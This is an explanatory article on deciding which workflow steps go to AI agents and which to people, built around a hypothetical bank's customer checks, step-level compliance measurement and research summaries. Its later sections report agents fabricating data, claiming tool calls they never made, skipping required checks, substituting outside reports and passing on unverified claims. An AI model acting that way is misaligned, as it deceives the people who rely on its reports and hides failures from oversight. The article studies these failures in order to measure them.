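# Stage-Selective Delegation Between AI Agents and Human Workers

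## Dividing a workflow between AI agents and people

Stage-selective delegation means using evidence about each step of a workflow to decide whether an AI agent or a person should do it. A workflow is a sequence of steps that produces one result, such as a settled insurance claim or an open bank account. A step, which some authors call a stage, is a part of the workflow with its own input, output and test of success. An agent is an AI system that not only answers questions but also uses tools to carry out steps, for example by opening files, querying databases, filling in forms or sending messages. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes an agent as a foundation model joined to a "harness", the software that gives the model context, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results.

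Testing an AI agent on each step of a workflow, as well as on the finished result, lets an organisation keep the agent for the steps it does well and assign the others to people. If the organisation tests only the finished result, it can only accept or reject the agent for the whole workflow.

### A bank's customer check

A hypothetical bank must check every new business customer before it opens an account. An AI agent does all five steps of the check, and the bank has compared the agent's work with the written procedure over many past cases.

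| Step | What the worker produces | Test of success | Agent's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A file with the application and supporting documents | No required document is missing | 98% |
| Document extraction | A record of names, dates, addresses and owners | Every field matches the documents | 95% |
| Sanctions screening | A list of possible matches with official sanctions lists | The list contains every true match | 99% |
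| Risk rating | A rating of low, medium or high, with reasons | The rating follows the bank's rules | 80% |
| Decision | Acceptance, refusal or a request for more information | The outcome follows from the record and the policy | 97% |

The last column shows the agent's measured compliance, which is the share of runs in which it does a step as the procedure or quality standard requires. The bank should measure its own staff in the same way, because an agent's compliance rate of 80% is a reason to move a step to someone else only if they do better.

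Risk rating is the obvious problem, and the bank has two remedies. Reassignment gives the step to a person in every case. Escalation leaves the step with the agent but sends individual cases to a person, for example when the customer's parent company is owned by another company abroad.

Reassignment takes more of the analyst's time than escalation, but escalation needs a warning sign that separates doubtful cases from sound ones. Suppose the agent would rate 80 of 100 customers correctly and a compliance analyst would rate 95 correctly. Reassigning all 100 to the analyst yields 95 correct ratings. If the agent instead escalates 30 cases that include 15 of its 20 errors, it rates 65 of the remaining 70 correctly. An analyst who rates 95% of the escalated cases correctly brings the total to about 93 or 94, with less than a third of the labour. If the agent picks the 30 cases no better than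 at random, the total falls to about 84 or 85. The analyst may also be less accurate on escalated cases, because the 95% comes from ordinary files and the escalated ones are the most unusual. If the agent escalates the same 15 errors but the analyst rates only 80% of the 30 cases correctly, the total is 89.

The automation rate is the share of cases completed without a person doing or checking any part of them. With reassignment it is zero because an analyst works on every file, even though the agent still does four of the five steps. With the well-aimed escalation it is 70%, if nobody checks the other steps. Error tolerance is the highest error rate an organisation accepts among results released without human review. The agent makes 5 rating errors in the 70 unreviewed cases, or about 7%, so a bank with a tolerance of 5% would have to escalate more cases or choose more accurately which ones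 to escalate.

A bank can also leave the step with the agent and add verification, which means checking the step's output before anyone uses it. Xu and colleagues formally separate execution from verification. Execution turns a task and a starting state of the files and records into a series of actions, a new state and an outcome. Verification takes the task and these results and produces an assessment. A program, a person or another AI model can do the checking. For example, the coding benchmark SWE-bench runs tests on the software that an agent has modified. In the bank, an analyst who reviews the agent's ratings is verifying, while the agent is still doing the step. A person who produces good ratings from scratch may still overlook a bad one that comes with plausible reasons, so the bank needs to measure performance at each activity separately.

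### From step rates to the whole workflow

If the steps fail independently and all of them must succeed, the probability that the whole workflow succeeds is the product of the step rates:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If the agent does all five steps, the success rate for a whole file is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 0.72. More than a quarter of the files contain at least one failed step, although four of the five rates are 95% or higher. Assigning risk rating to an analyst who succeeds 95% of the time raises the product to about 0.85. If the agent kept risk rating, perfect document extraction would raise the product only to about 0.75, and perfecting all four other steps would raise it only to 0.80, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor.

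Independence means that a failure at one step does not change the chance of a failure at another. In real files, one failure can cause another. A blurred scan spoils the extraction, and the misspelt name then spoils the sanctions screening. The workers may also share a weakness. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that failures become more correlated when too many tasks go to agents of the same kind. From the five rates alone, overall success could be anywhere between 0.69, if no file has two failures, and 0.80, if every other failure falls on a file whose risk rating is also wrong. With the analyst, the range is 0.84 to 0.95. The ranges do not overlap, so the analyst raises overall success under any pattern of dependence, as long as the other four rates stay the same.

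How the bank obtained its rates matters at least as much. If its testers gave each step a correct input, each rate assumes that all earlier steps went right, and the product of the rates is exact even if the steps aren't independent. If they measured on live files, the later rates already include errors from earlier steps, and multiplying the rates counts those errors twice. Suppose a rating can be right only when the first three steps were right, which happens in about 92% of files. An 80% rate on live files then means about 87% on files where those steps were right. An analyst who worked from the same records without correcting them could never exceed 92%, and part of the error rate measured at step four would be due to step two.

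The rule also assumes that a workflow complies if every step passes, which *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) disputes. Some requirements, such as referral thresholds, authority limits and duties to review, apply to the whole ordered record of what happened, so a check of one step cannot evaluate them. For example, the bank's policy might require a second reviewer whenever a file has gone back to the customer twice. Intake could be correct each time, as could the rating and the decision, but no step's test counts the returns. More accurate step checks would not help, because the evidence is not in any single step. High step rates are therefore necessary for this bank but not sufficient.

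Moving a step adds a handover, the point where work and information pass from one worker, human or AI, to the next. Information can get lost there. In one arrangement in *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), for example, each later agent received only the previous agent's summary. Moving a step may also break up a chain, a run of consecutive AI steps with a human check only at the end. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that the reliability of neighbouring steps can change who should do a given step.

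### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The question of who should do what is older than AI agents. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on research for air navigation and traffic control, and one of its chapters set out eleven statements about the relative strengths of people and machines. People appeared better at:

- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
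- storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines appeared better at:

- responding quickly and applying force smoothly
- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many things at once

Read literally, the list is a rule to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. In the bank, this rule would assign sanctions screening to a machine and risk rating to a person. It would also assign document extraction to a person because the work depends on perceiving patterns, although AI agents can already read scanned passports. Fitts and his co-authors partly anticipated this, since they wrote of "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what future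 machines would do.

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) recounts how later critics went further. They pointed out that the list gives no guidance on tasks that people and machines both do well or both do badly. It also assigns each function permanently to one or the other, whereas a person and a computer might take turns as conditions change (dynamic allocation). The most radical critics, including Dekker and Woods, rejected the whole exercise as a "substitution myth". They argued that a machine that takes over a task does more than fill a human gap, because the people around it then work differently and acquire new weaknesses. For example, an analyst who no longer reads customers' documents may become worse at sensing when something in a file is odd.

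De Winter and Dodou still defend the list because they think it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when a machine surpasses them at it. But they treat it as a theory that explains past allocations, not as a guide for engineers. That limit matters most to the bank, which has to measure how well this agent rates this kind of customer because it can't work that out from general statements about people and machines.

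In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single choice between person and machine with a separate choice for each of four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the bank's workflow, intake and extraction acquire information, screening and risk rating analyse it, the decision is the choice of what to do, and opening the account is the action. A single step can be divided the same way. For risk rating, the agent could collect the ownership data and calculate a score while an analyst chooses the rating. The bank should therefore find out which part of a step goes wrong before it takes the whole step away from the agent. Parasuraman and colleagues also made the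 critics' point about substitution, that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) examined people's preferences about delegation rather than performance. Workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk were paid to judge tasks, one at a time, from a set of 100 that ranged from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. They rated each task's difficulty, its risk and their trust in an AI agent to do it, and those who imagined doing the task themselves also rated their motivation. They then chose one of four degrees of delegation: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and the person assists, or the AI does everything. The most common choice was for the person to lead with AI assistance, and none of the 100 tasks had an average preference for full automation. Trust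 correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate. Risk showed no significant correlation, contrary to Lubars and Tan's expectation.

Those results are weak evidence about any single task. Each task had about five respondents in each of two versions of the survey, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. The survey also predates the agents that organisations now use. It does show that preferences about who should do a step are separate from measurements of who does it well. For example, a bank may have good reasons to keep a person making the final decision that are unrelated to the agent's 97%.

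### What a delegate receives besides the work

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define delegation as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. When an analyst at the bank takes over risk rating, authority means that the analyst may open the original documents, ask the customer for another one and send a faulty record back to extraction. Responsibility means that the analyst must act when the rating goes wrong. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain a result and bear its consequences. That duty has to rest with someone who can pay the bank's fine, which an agent cannot do, although Xu and colleagues describe the agent itself as accountable for delegated work.

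When the bank transfers the work without the authority, the person who receives it becomes what Tomašev and colleagues, using the researcher Madeleine Elish's term, call a "moral crumple zone", a human expert who lacks meaningful control over the outcome and is there only to absorb liability. An analyst with forty seconds per file and a single "approve" button would be in that position. Asking for approval more often does not solve the problem, because people who receive too many requests start to approve them by habit.

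The opposite fault appears when agents delegate to further agents and nobody near the customer can say who did what. Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything done downstream or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. The first option would need an operator or insurer behind the agent, but a bank could build the second now.

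They also name properties of a task that should determine how much authority is delegated with it. Three matter most directly for the bank: criticality (how bad a failure would be), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it) and verifiability (how easily anyone can check the result). The bank can easily reverse a draft rating, but not a payment that has left a sanctioned customer's account. Verifiability leads to a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which a task is delegated only if someone can check its outcome precisely, and is otherwise split until someone can. The bank could split risk rating into finding the owners, looking up each country's risk, applying the scoring table and writing the reasons, and might find that only writing the reasons needs an analyst. The framework is a proposal, and no trial has shown that it improves results, but it makes clear that deciding to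 move a step also means deciding who holds which powers and duties.

### Four choices

Every organisation that divides a workflow this way has to choose what to measure, what threshold to set, who takes over a step, and when to return it to the agent.

The bank can measure the final result, the outcome of each step, or how the worker carried out the step. A correct rating reached without a required lookup passes an outcome test but fails a procedural one. The bank must also decide whether to test on clean inputs or live files, and whether to test the analyst on the same cases as the agent.

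The reliability of a threshold depends on the evidence behind it. If the agent rates 16 of 20 test files correctly, its measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. With 160 correct out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) therefore distinguishes what an AI workflow can achieve from what an organisation has enough evidence to delegate safely. If a bank makes little use of its agent, the agent may be weak, or the bank may have tested it too little. Expert time spent on tests before deployment can save more expert time later. *READY or Not* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the organisation runs the agent on representative cases, selects the cheapest oversight policy that meets its limits on reliability and risk, then freezes that policy and tests it on cases not used in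 the selection. Otherwise, a policy could look reliable only because it had been fitted to the original test files.

Who takes over a task depends partly on skill and price, and partly on how involved the person needs to be. *Redesign your workflow*, a guide on the Australian government's AI website, describes four patterns. A person can approve every output before use, watch the agent and intervene, inspect a sample, or handle only the exceptions that the agent flags. The guide recommends approving every output where the business impact is high, and sampling where the impact is low and the volume very high. In its example of client onboarding, AI drafts quotes for staff to review and automatically sends reminders about missing documents on days 3 and 7, after which staff phone the client. The guide advises businesses to track accuracy but gives no error rate at which to reassign a task,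 so each organisation has to set its own.

It is easy to forget about returning a step to the agent, because once the analyst does every risk rating, the agent produces no new ratings to measure. The bank can keep measuring the agent by letting it rate some files in parallel and comparing its answers with the analyst's, without using them. The bank should also require a higher success rate for returning the step than for taking it away. With a single threshold of 85%, an agent whose measured rate wavers between 84% and 86% would lose and regain the step every month. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same oscillation among barely qualified delegates and suggest waiting periods or rising fees to reduce it. Somebody must also have the power to reassign the step. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls this power invocation authority and notes that it can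 lie with the human operator, with a computer, or with both through mutual suggestions and approvals. Whoever holds it in the bank should consider that human skills fade too, so an analyst who takes the step over after the agent has done every rating for two years may no longer succeed 95% of the time.

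## Measuring compliance at each step: agents running standard operating procedures

A standard operating procedure is a written description of the steps staff must take for a given kind of case, the order of those steps and how to handle exceptions. An agent can give the answer the procedure would have produced without following the procedure. Suppose 98 of the bank's next 100 applicants are on no sanctions list. An agent that reports "no match" every time, without searching, is right 98% of the time, close to the 99% the bank measured for an agent that does search, but it misses both of the applicants the step is meant to catch.

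Similar shortcuts appear in tests of real models. Huang, Chua and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, gave 18 models a total of 90,000 payment tasks. Ten models completed nearly every task but sometimes skipped a required confirmation at checkout, while the other eight never skipped it. The gaps were small, at most 5.45%, but the success rate did not reveal them. Flynt (2026) argues in *GroundEval* that "the evidence path is part of the answer" when an agent works with stored records.

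### Two ways to give an agent a procedure

Much of the evidence on whole procedures comes from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks built at Amazon. A language model wrote procedures, case data and software tools for ten kinds of work, from aircraft inspection to patient registration, and human experts checked the results. The tools return stored answers, so every agent gets the same facts. In the procedure closest to the bank's check, Know Your Business, the agent must verify a company's registration, licences, tax identity and owners, look for sanctioned individuals, and then either approve the company or escalate it to a person. The 2025 success rates, 27% and 48% for two agent designs, are out of date, but one failure from those runs is still instructive. When the tool that calculates a user's trust score broke down, an agent carried on with a made-up number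 between 0 and 100, which can easily lead to the right decision.

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) used a later release of SOP-Bench to compare two ways of giving an agent its instructions. They first rewrote each procedure to name the exact tools, thresholds and exceptions, and to mark what the agent must, should or may do. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure in its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before any case. In the other, a server released one step at a time through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and tools. The model had to submit a record of each step before it saw the next.

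The researchers ran 15,475 trials in 13 domains with four open-weight models: the small Ministral 3 8B, the larger DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, and Kimi K2.5, which they class as the most capable. Each model did each task once under each condition. The adherence results cover only 12 domains because the video annotation procedure branches too widely for the measure to work.

For each run, they compared the set of tools the agent called (C) with the set the task was expected to need (N):

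coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

A run is adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5, and process adherence is the share of adherent runs. A correct answer is a grounded success if the run was adherent and an ungrounded answer if it was not. Four imaginary runs on a company that should be escalated show the difference. The procedure expects four tools: registration, licence, tax identity and sanctions.

| Run | Tools called | Coverage | Agent's decision | Classification |
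|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Registration, tax identity, sanctions | 0.75 | Escalate | Grounded success |
| B | None | 0 | Escalate | Ungrounded answer |
| C | All four | 1 | Approve | Adherent but wrong |
| D | Registration | 0.25 | Approve | Not adherent and wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is 50%, because runs A and B are right. Process adherence is also 50%, from runs A and C. Grounded success is 25%, because only run A is in both groups. Run B makes up 25% of all runs but 50% of the correct answers, so anyone who quotes an ungrounded rate has to say whether it is a share of all runs or of correct answers.

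### Results

With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31–49% of each model's correct answers on Know Your Business were ungrounded (34 of 71 for Kimi). Schabert and Peters describe these answers as reached without calling any required tool, though their threshold would also include runs that called one or two of those tools but fewer than half. When the server released one step at a time, the share fell to zero for three models and to 8% for Ministral.

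Under step-by-step delivery, Kimi's correct answers fell from 71 to 54 out of 90 companies, but its grounded successes rose from 37 to 54. DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35, and its grounded successes fell from 37 to 35. A bank that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the full prompt for both models and received many decisions made with little or no checking. DeepSeek's result also shows that making an agent follow a procedure more closely doesn't necessarily increase the number of sound decisions. Because there are only two possible outcomes, approval or escalation, an agent that skips the checks can often be right by luck or by guessing from the application.

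Across the 12 domains, the effects were smaller:

| Model | Adherence, full prompt | Adherence, step by step | Grounded success, full prompt | Grounded success, step by step | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
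| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for every model, and ungrounded answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of all trials to 0.2–0.3%. Ordinary accuracy fell for the three stronger models, and GLM also lost some grounded success. Grounded success clearly rose only for Ministral, by 6.5 points. About two-thirds of that gain came from replacing ungrounded answers with grounded ones, since its ordinary accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Schabert and Peters conclude that the small model could do the individual steps but could not reliably work out the sequence from a long document.

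The effect of step-by-step delivery varied widely between procedures. Grounded success rose by 39.8 points in traffic spoofing detection, where agents given the full prompt had often abandoned the procedure. It fell by 21.6 points in video classification, which Schabert and Peters attribute to branching decisions that require the agent to look ahead. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the model reprocesses the accumulated conversation at each step. Even so, Ministral cost about one cent per trial, compared with more than four cents for Kimi.

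For an organisation deciding who should do a step, the step records may be more useful than the change in accuracy. In pilot runs on customer service, step-by-step delivery scored 14 points below the full prompt. The records showed two steps in which the agent reached the rule for escalating a case before the rule for marking it resolved. A second AI agent reordered the rules in less than a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points. If the company had reassigned those steps to a person instead, it would have paid someone to work around badly ordered instructions.

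The records also showed that one test was broken. In a warehouse procedure that Schabert and Peters excluded from the main results, a tool reported whether a barcode matched based on whether the order number was even. Its results differed from the official answers in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that relied on it could score at most 58.7%. DeepSeek scored 45% when it followed the steps. With the full prompt it scored 57%, because it ignored the tool and read the barcode result straight from the case data, which an auditor would reject.

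### What tool names leave out

Coverage is a lenient test because a run counts as adherent even if the agent skips half the expected tools, calls them in the wrong order, gives them the wrong company's name or ignores what they return. When Schabert and Peters counted a run as adherent only if the agent called every expected tool, step-by-step delivery lowered adherence for two models, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi.

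That reversal is hard to interpret because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs. Schabert and Peters tried to infer a list from successful runs, but lists based on full-prompt runs and step-by-step runs each made the other method look worse. The fall in ungrounded answers held for Ministral under every definition they tried, but for the three stronger models it depends on the definition. Part of the fall also results from the design, since the server withholds each step until the model reports on the previous one. They also debugged the procedures using records from step-by-step runs on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation, which may have favoured step-by-step delivery. An organisation testing its own workflow can avoid the missing-list problem by writing down the tools each step requires before it runs the agent.

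Other researchers use stricter tests. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) sorts tool calls into correct, missed, excess and out of sequence, and a run passes only if all its calls are correct and none is missing. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules about order, branches, the number of calls and the values passed to each tool, and a program checks them without any AI judge. One of their rules requires every name or number in the final answer to appear in something a tool returned. Their compliance score is one minus the broken rules' share of the total weight:

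score = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

The score depends heavily on the weights. If the bank has three equally weighted rules for sanctions screening and the agent breaks one, it scores 0.67. If the broken rule has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 1 each, the same run scores 0.33.

Elkoussy and Perez also used their rules to stop bad tool calls. Blocking a call with a warning, but letting the agent insist, improved compliance for five of seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst of the three settings for four models, because the agent had no chance to recover.

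Evidence of compliance should come from the software that runs the tools, not from the agent's own account. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants, some weaker models claimed to have completed tool calls they had never made. Some stronger models made the call but misread the result, and repeatedly told a patient that an appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked July 3.

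### Corrupt success

An agent that calls every required tool can still misreport what it found. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, propose procedure-aware evaluation, which compares what the agent read, what it did, what it said and what the policy allows. They call a result a corrupt success when the agent completes the task but breaks at least one of six requirements:

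- its actions follow the policy
- its statements about the policy are accurate
- it does what it says it has done
- the facts it reports match the records
- it respects the user's wishes
- it answers the user's questions

They applied the method to three models released in 2025 on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline and retail customer service. Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's reported successes were corrupt. Excluding corrupt successes cut GPT-5's success rate in retail from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, which dropped Mistral below Kimi. GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

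In one airline case, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded more compensation. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, then transferred her to a human agent with a summary that began "Gold member". The benchmark gave GPT-5 full marks because it had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. A coverage test would also have passed the lookup. The human agent would have received a false claim that appeared to have been checked.

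These rates come from an AI judge, GPT-5, which also assessed its own runs. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and confirmed 94–95% of them for each model. That review covered only runs the judge had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Flaws in the benchmark also caused some of the flagged cases. In one, the simulated customer approved a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking.

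All six requirements carry the same weight, so one unanswered question rules out a success just as a wrong refund amount does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

### Which rules count

The same problem is larger in the runs checked with AgentPex, a Microsoft Research tool that Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built and describe in *Willful Disobedience*. It uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's written instructions and check a record of the agent's work against them. They used it to check 424 customer-service runs by three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini). Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one rule violation.

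That figure may be less alarming than it sounds because the most common violation was a breach of format. The instructions prohibited writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule 449 times, out of 723 recorded violations, across 128 of its 140 runs. At most 12 runs (9%) can be fully compliant if the rule counts, but the rate could be far higher if it doesn't.

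Rarer violations were more serious. Claude failed 30 times to check that a change had gone through, and skipped a required calculator 11 times. O4-mini never broke the same-message rule, but 7 times it changed an account without first doing a required identity check. O4-mini's overall AgentPex score was slightly higher than Claude's, at 62.9 versus 57.6 out of 100, but a bank would probably prefer Claude because skipping identity checks is more serious than breaking the same-message rule.

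Sharma and colleagues point out two further distortions. The tool may file one instruction under two headings and penalise the same mistake twice, and a single early error may cause several later ones. They recommend that developers separate mandatory rules from advisory ones, and warn that staff will stop reading alerts if trivial breaches arrive alongside dangerous ones. When the bank is deciding who does a step, a rule should be mandatory only if breaking it would also count against a human worker. The bank would be unlikely to take risk rating away from an analyst because of how she laid out her messages, so applying a layout rule to the agent alone would bias the comparison.

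### From a step log to a compliance rate

Once the bank has chosen its mandatory rules, it can turn a log of the agent's work into a rate for each step. For sanctions screening, part of the log might look like this:

| File | Step required? | Searched every owner? | Searched before the rating? | Matches correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| 102 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Fail |
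| 103 | No, the applicant withdrew | – | – | – | Not counted |
| 104 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fail |

File 102 fails because the agent left out an owner, even though the answer happened to be correct. File 103 does not count because the procedure did not call for the step. Skipping the step on a file that needed it would count as a failure.

Suppose the agent passes on 46 of the 50 files that required the step, or 92%. As with the risk ratings, the true rate could be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives the plausible range: if the bank repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for small tests of this kind, or a Bayesian alternative. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of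 files and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.92 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 81% to 97%. The agent could be better than an analyst who gets 95% right, or much worse, so 50 files are too few to decide whether to keep the step with the agent or move it. With 460 passes out of 500, the interval is 89–94%, which lies below the analyst's 95%. The analyst's rate also needs an interval, unless the bank has measured that rate on a very large number of files. The bank needs a separate test of the release rule to decide how high the lower end must be before work goes out unreviewed.

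The textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 84% to nearly 100% for the same 50 files, which is too optimistic at the lower end. The formula fails if the agent passes all 50, because it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval in that case is 93% to 100%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 cases, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

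Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results from 15 to 100 cases, and advises against calculating any interval from fewer than 15. Even the Wilson interval is less reliable when the test is very small and the step rarely fails. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), it contained the true rate only 89% of the time with 11 cases and a true rate of 95%.

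The formula assumes that the files are independent. If the 50 files include ten subsidiaries of one group with the same confusing ownership chart, the agent will tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong, and the interval will be too narrow. The bank also has to measure five steps, each with its own interval. If these are 95% intervals and their errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one doesn't contain the true rate. Widening each interval to about 99% would raise the chance that all five contain their true rates to 95%.

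Finally, if an AI judge fills in the log, rather than a person or a fixed program, its scores need correcting even when it agrees closely with human reviewers. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected scores were most likely to find a nonexistent difference when agreement was around 0.80–0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". With pass/fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

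Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge passes 460 of 500 runs, or 92%. Staff then label 50 of those runs and pass 43, where the judge had passed 46. The judge's pass rate on those 50 runs was 6 points too high, so in the simplest version of the method the corrected rate is 86%. The new interval has to include the uncertainty from estimating those 6 points with only 50 labels. Staff must also pick the 50 at random, because a sample of suspicious-looking runs would show the judge's bias on those runs and not on the other 450.

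## Handing one failed step to a person: the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford experiment

Once an organisation knows which step its agent gets wrong, it still needs to know whether the agent can finish the job after a person has done that step. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, as part of a wider comparison of people and agents. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, chose 16 office tasks that draw on skills in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a company's landing page. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task and let them use any software they liked, including AI. Four agents also did every task once: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or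 Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 48 human runs and 64 agent runs.

### From screen recordings to steps

A recording of a person's work on a computer is a list of thousands of clicks and key presses, which is hard to compare with an agent's commands. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the recordings of both people and agents into steps. A program compared each screenshot with the next and marked a boundary wherever the picture changed sharply, for example when the worker switched from a browser to a code editor. This produced too many boundaries, because zooming in on a page also changes the picture. A language model then merged neighbouring segments that served the same purpose and described the goal of each resulting step in plain words. A model then matched the steps of two workers on the same task, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

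Across all pairs of a person and an agent, 74.6% of steps matched. The figure was 84.4% when the agent had reached the end of the task and the person had used no AI. Matched steps almost always came in the same order. On the design tasks, the match was not statistically significant. Matching matters for delegation because an organisation can swap workers at a single step only if both divide the job in roughly the same places. Within a step, the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly used ordinary applications. A person who takes over halfway through a step may therefore find an unfinished script instead of an unfinished spreadsheet.

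### Quality, time and cost

A program scored each run at a series of checkpoints and gave partial credit.

| Skill | Tasks | People | Average of four agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 4 | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% (Manus) |
| Engineering | 4 | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% (OpenHands, Claude) |
| Computation | 4 | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% (Manus) |
| Writing | 2 | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% (OpenHands, Claude) |
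| Design | 2 | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% (ChatGPT Agent) |

Overall, people scored 84.6% and the agents scored between 34.5% and 53.0%, a gap of about 32 to 50 percentage points. Wang and colleagues describe the agents' success rates as 32.5–49.5% lower than people's, but their appendix gives the same figures for a different comparison, between how far the agents got and how much they got right.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Manus had the highest overall score of the four agents but scored zero on engineering. In computation it came within about four points of the freelancers, so giving those tasks to people would have gained little. Each skill had two or four tasks, so one unusual task could change any of these figures a lot.

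On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time than people. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. Those prices exclude the labour of checking the agents' results, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge people may still have to do.

### Invented bill data

One task, which people found trivial, was to enter figures from scanned bills in a spreadsheet. An agent that couldn't extract the data made up plausible numbers and put them in an Excel file without disclosing this, even in its recorded reasoning. In another run, an agent had trouble extracting figures from the company reports the user supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead.

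When an agent hides a failed step, the organisation can't tell which step to reassign. Suppose the bank's agent can't read a blurred ownership chart and invents two owners. Sanctions screening finds no match for the invented names, the risk rating comes out low, and the decision follows correctly from the record. The log shows five completed steps. If the bank later learns that the customer is under sanctions, it may blame the screening step and give it to an analyst, who will screen the same invented names. Escalation also fails if it relies on the agent to report its own difficulties.

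Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the method that turned recordings into steps, whose descriptions often repeated the user's instruction. It described one step as a script to extract data from five receipts, although the agent had made up five entries. Someone has to compare the extracted record with the original receipts to locate the failure.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage fabrication when it rewards an agent for producing an output without checking how the agent made it, but they did not test this. The problem persists in newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, describes a commission for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, a failure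 that a client who looked only at the picture would have missed.

The agent could also process the bills itself when the researchers gave it a description of how people had done the task. It viewed the bills one by one, extracted the figures and combined them correctly. The same kind of help did nothing for an agent that could not navigate a file directory, probably because it already knew the procedure but could not carry it out. If a worked example fixes the agent's errors, a bank can leave the step with the agent.

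### One step done by a person

The teaming demonstration used a data-analysis task that Manus had failed because it never got past the first step, navigating a directory and collecting the data files. In a second run, a person did that step and gave the files to Manus. The agent then did the analysis and produced a correct Excel file, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

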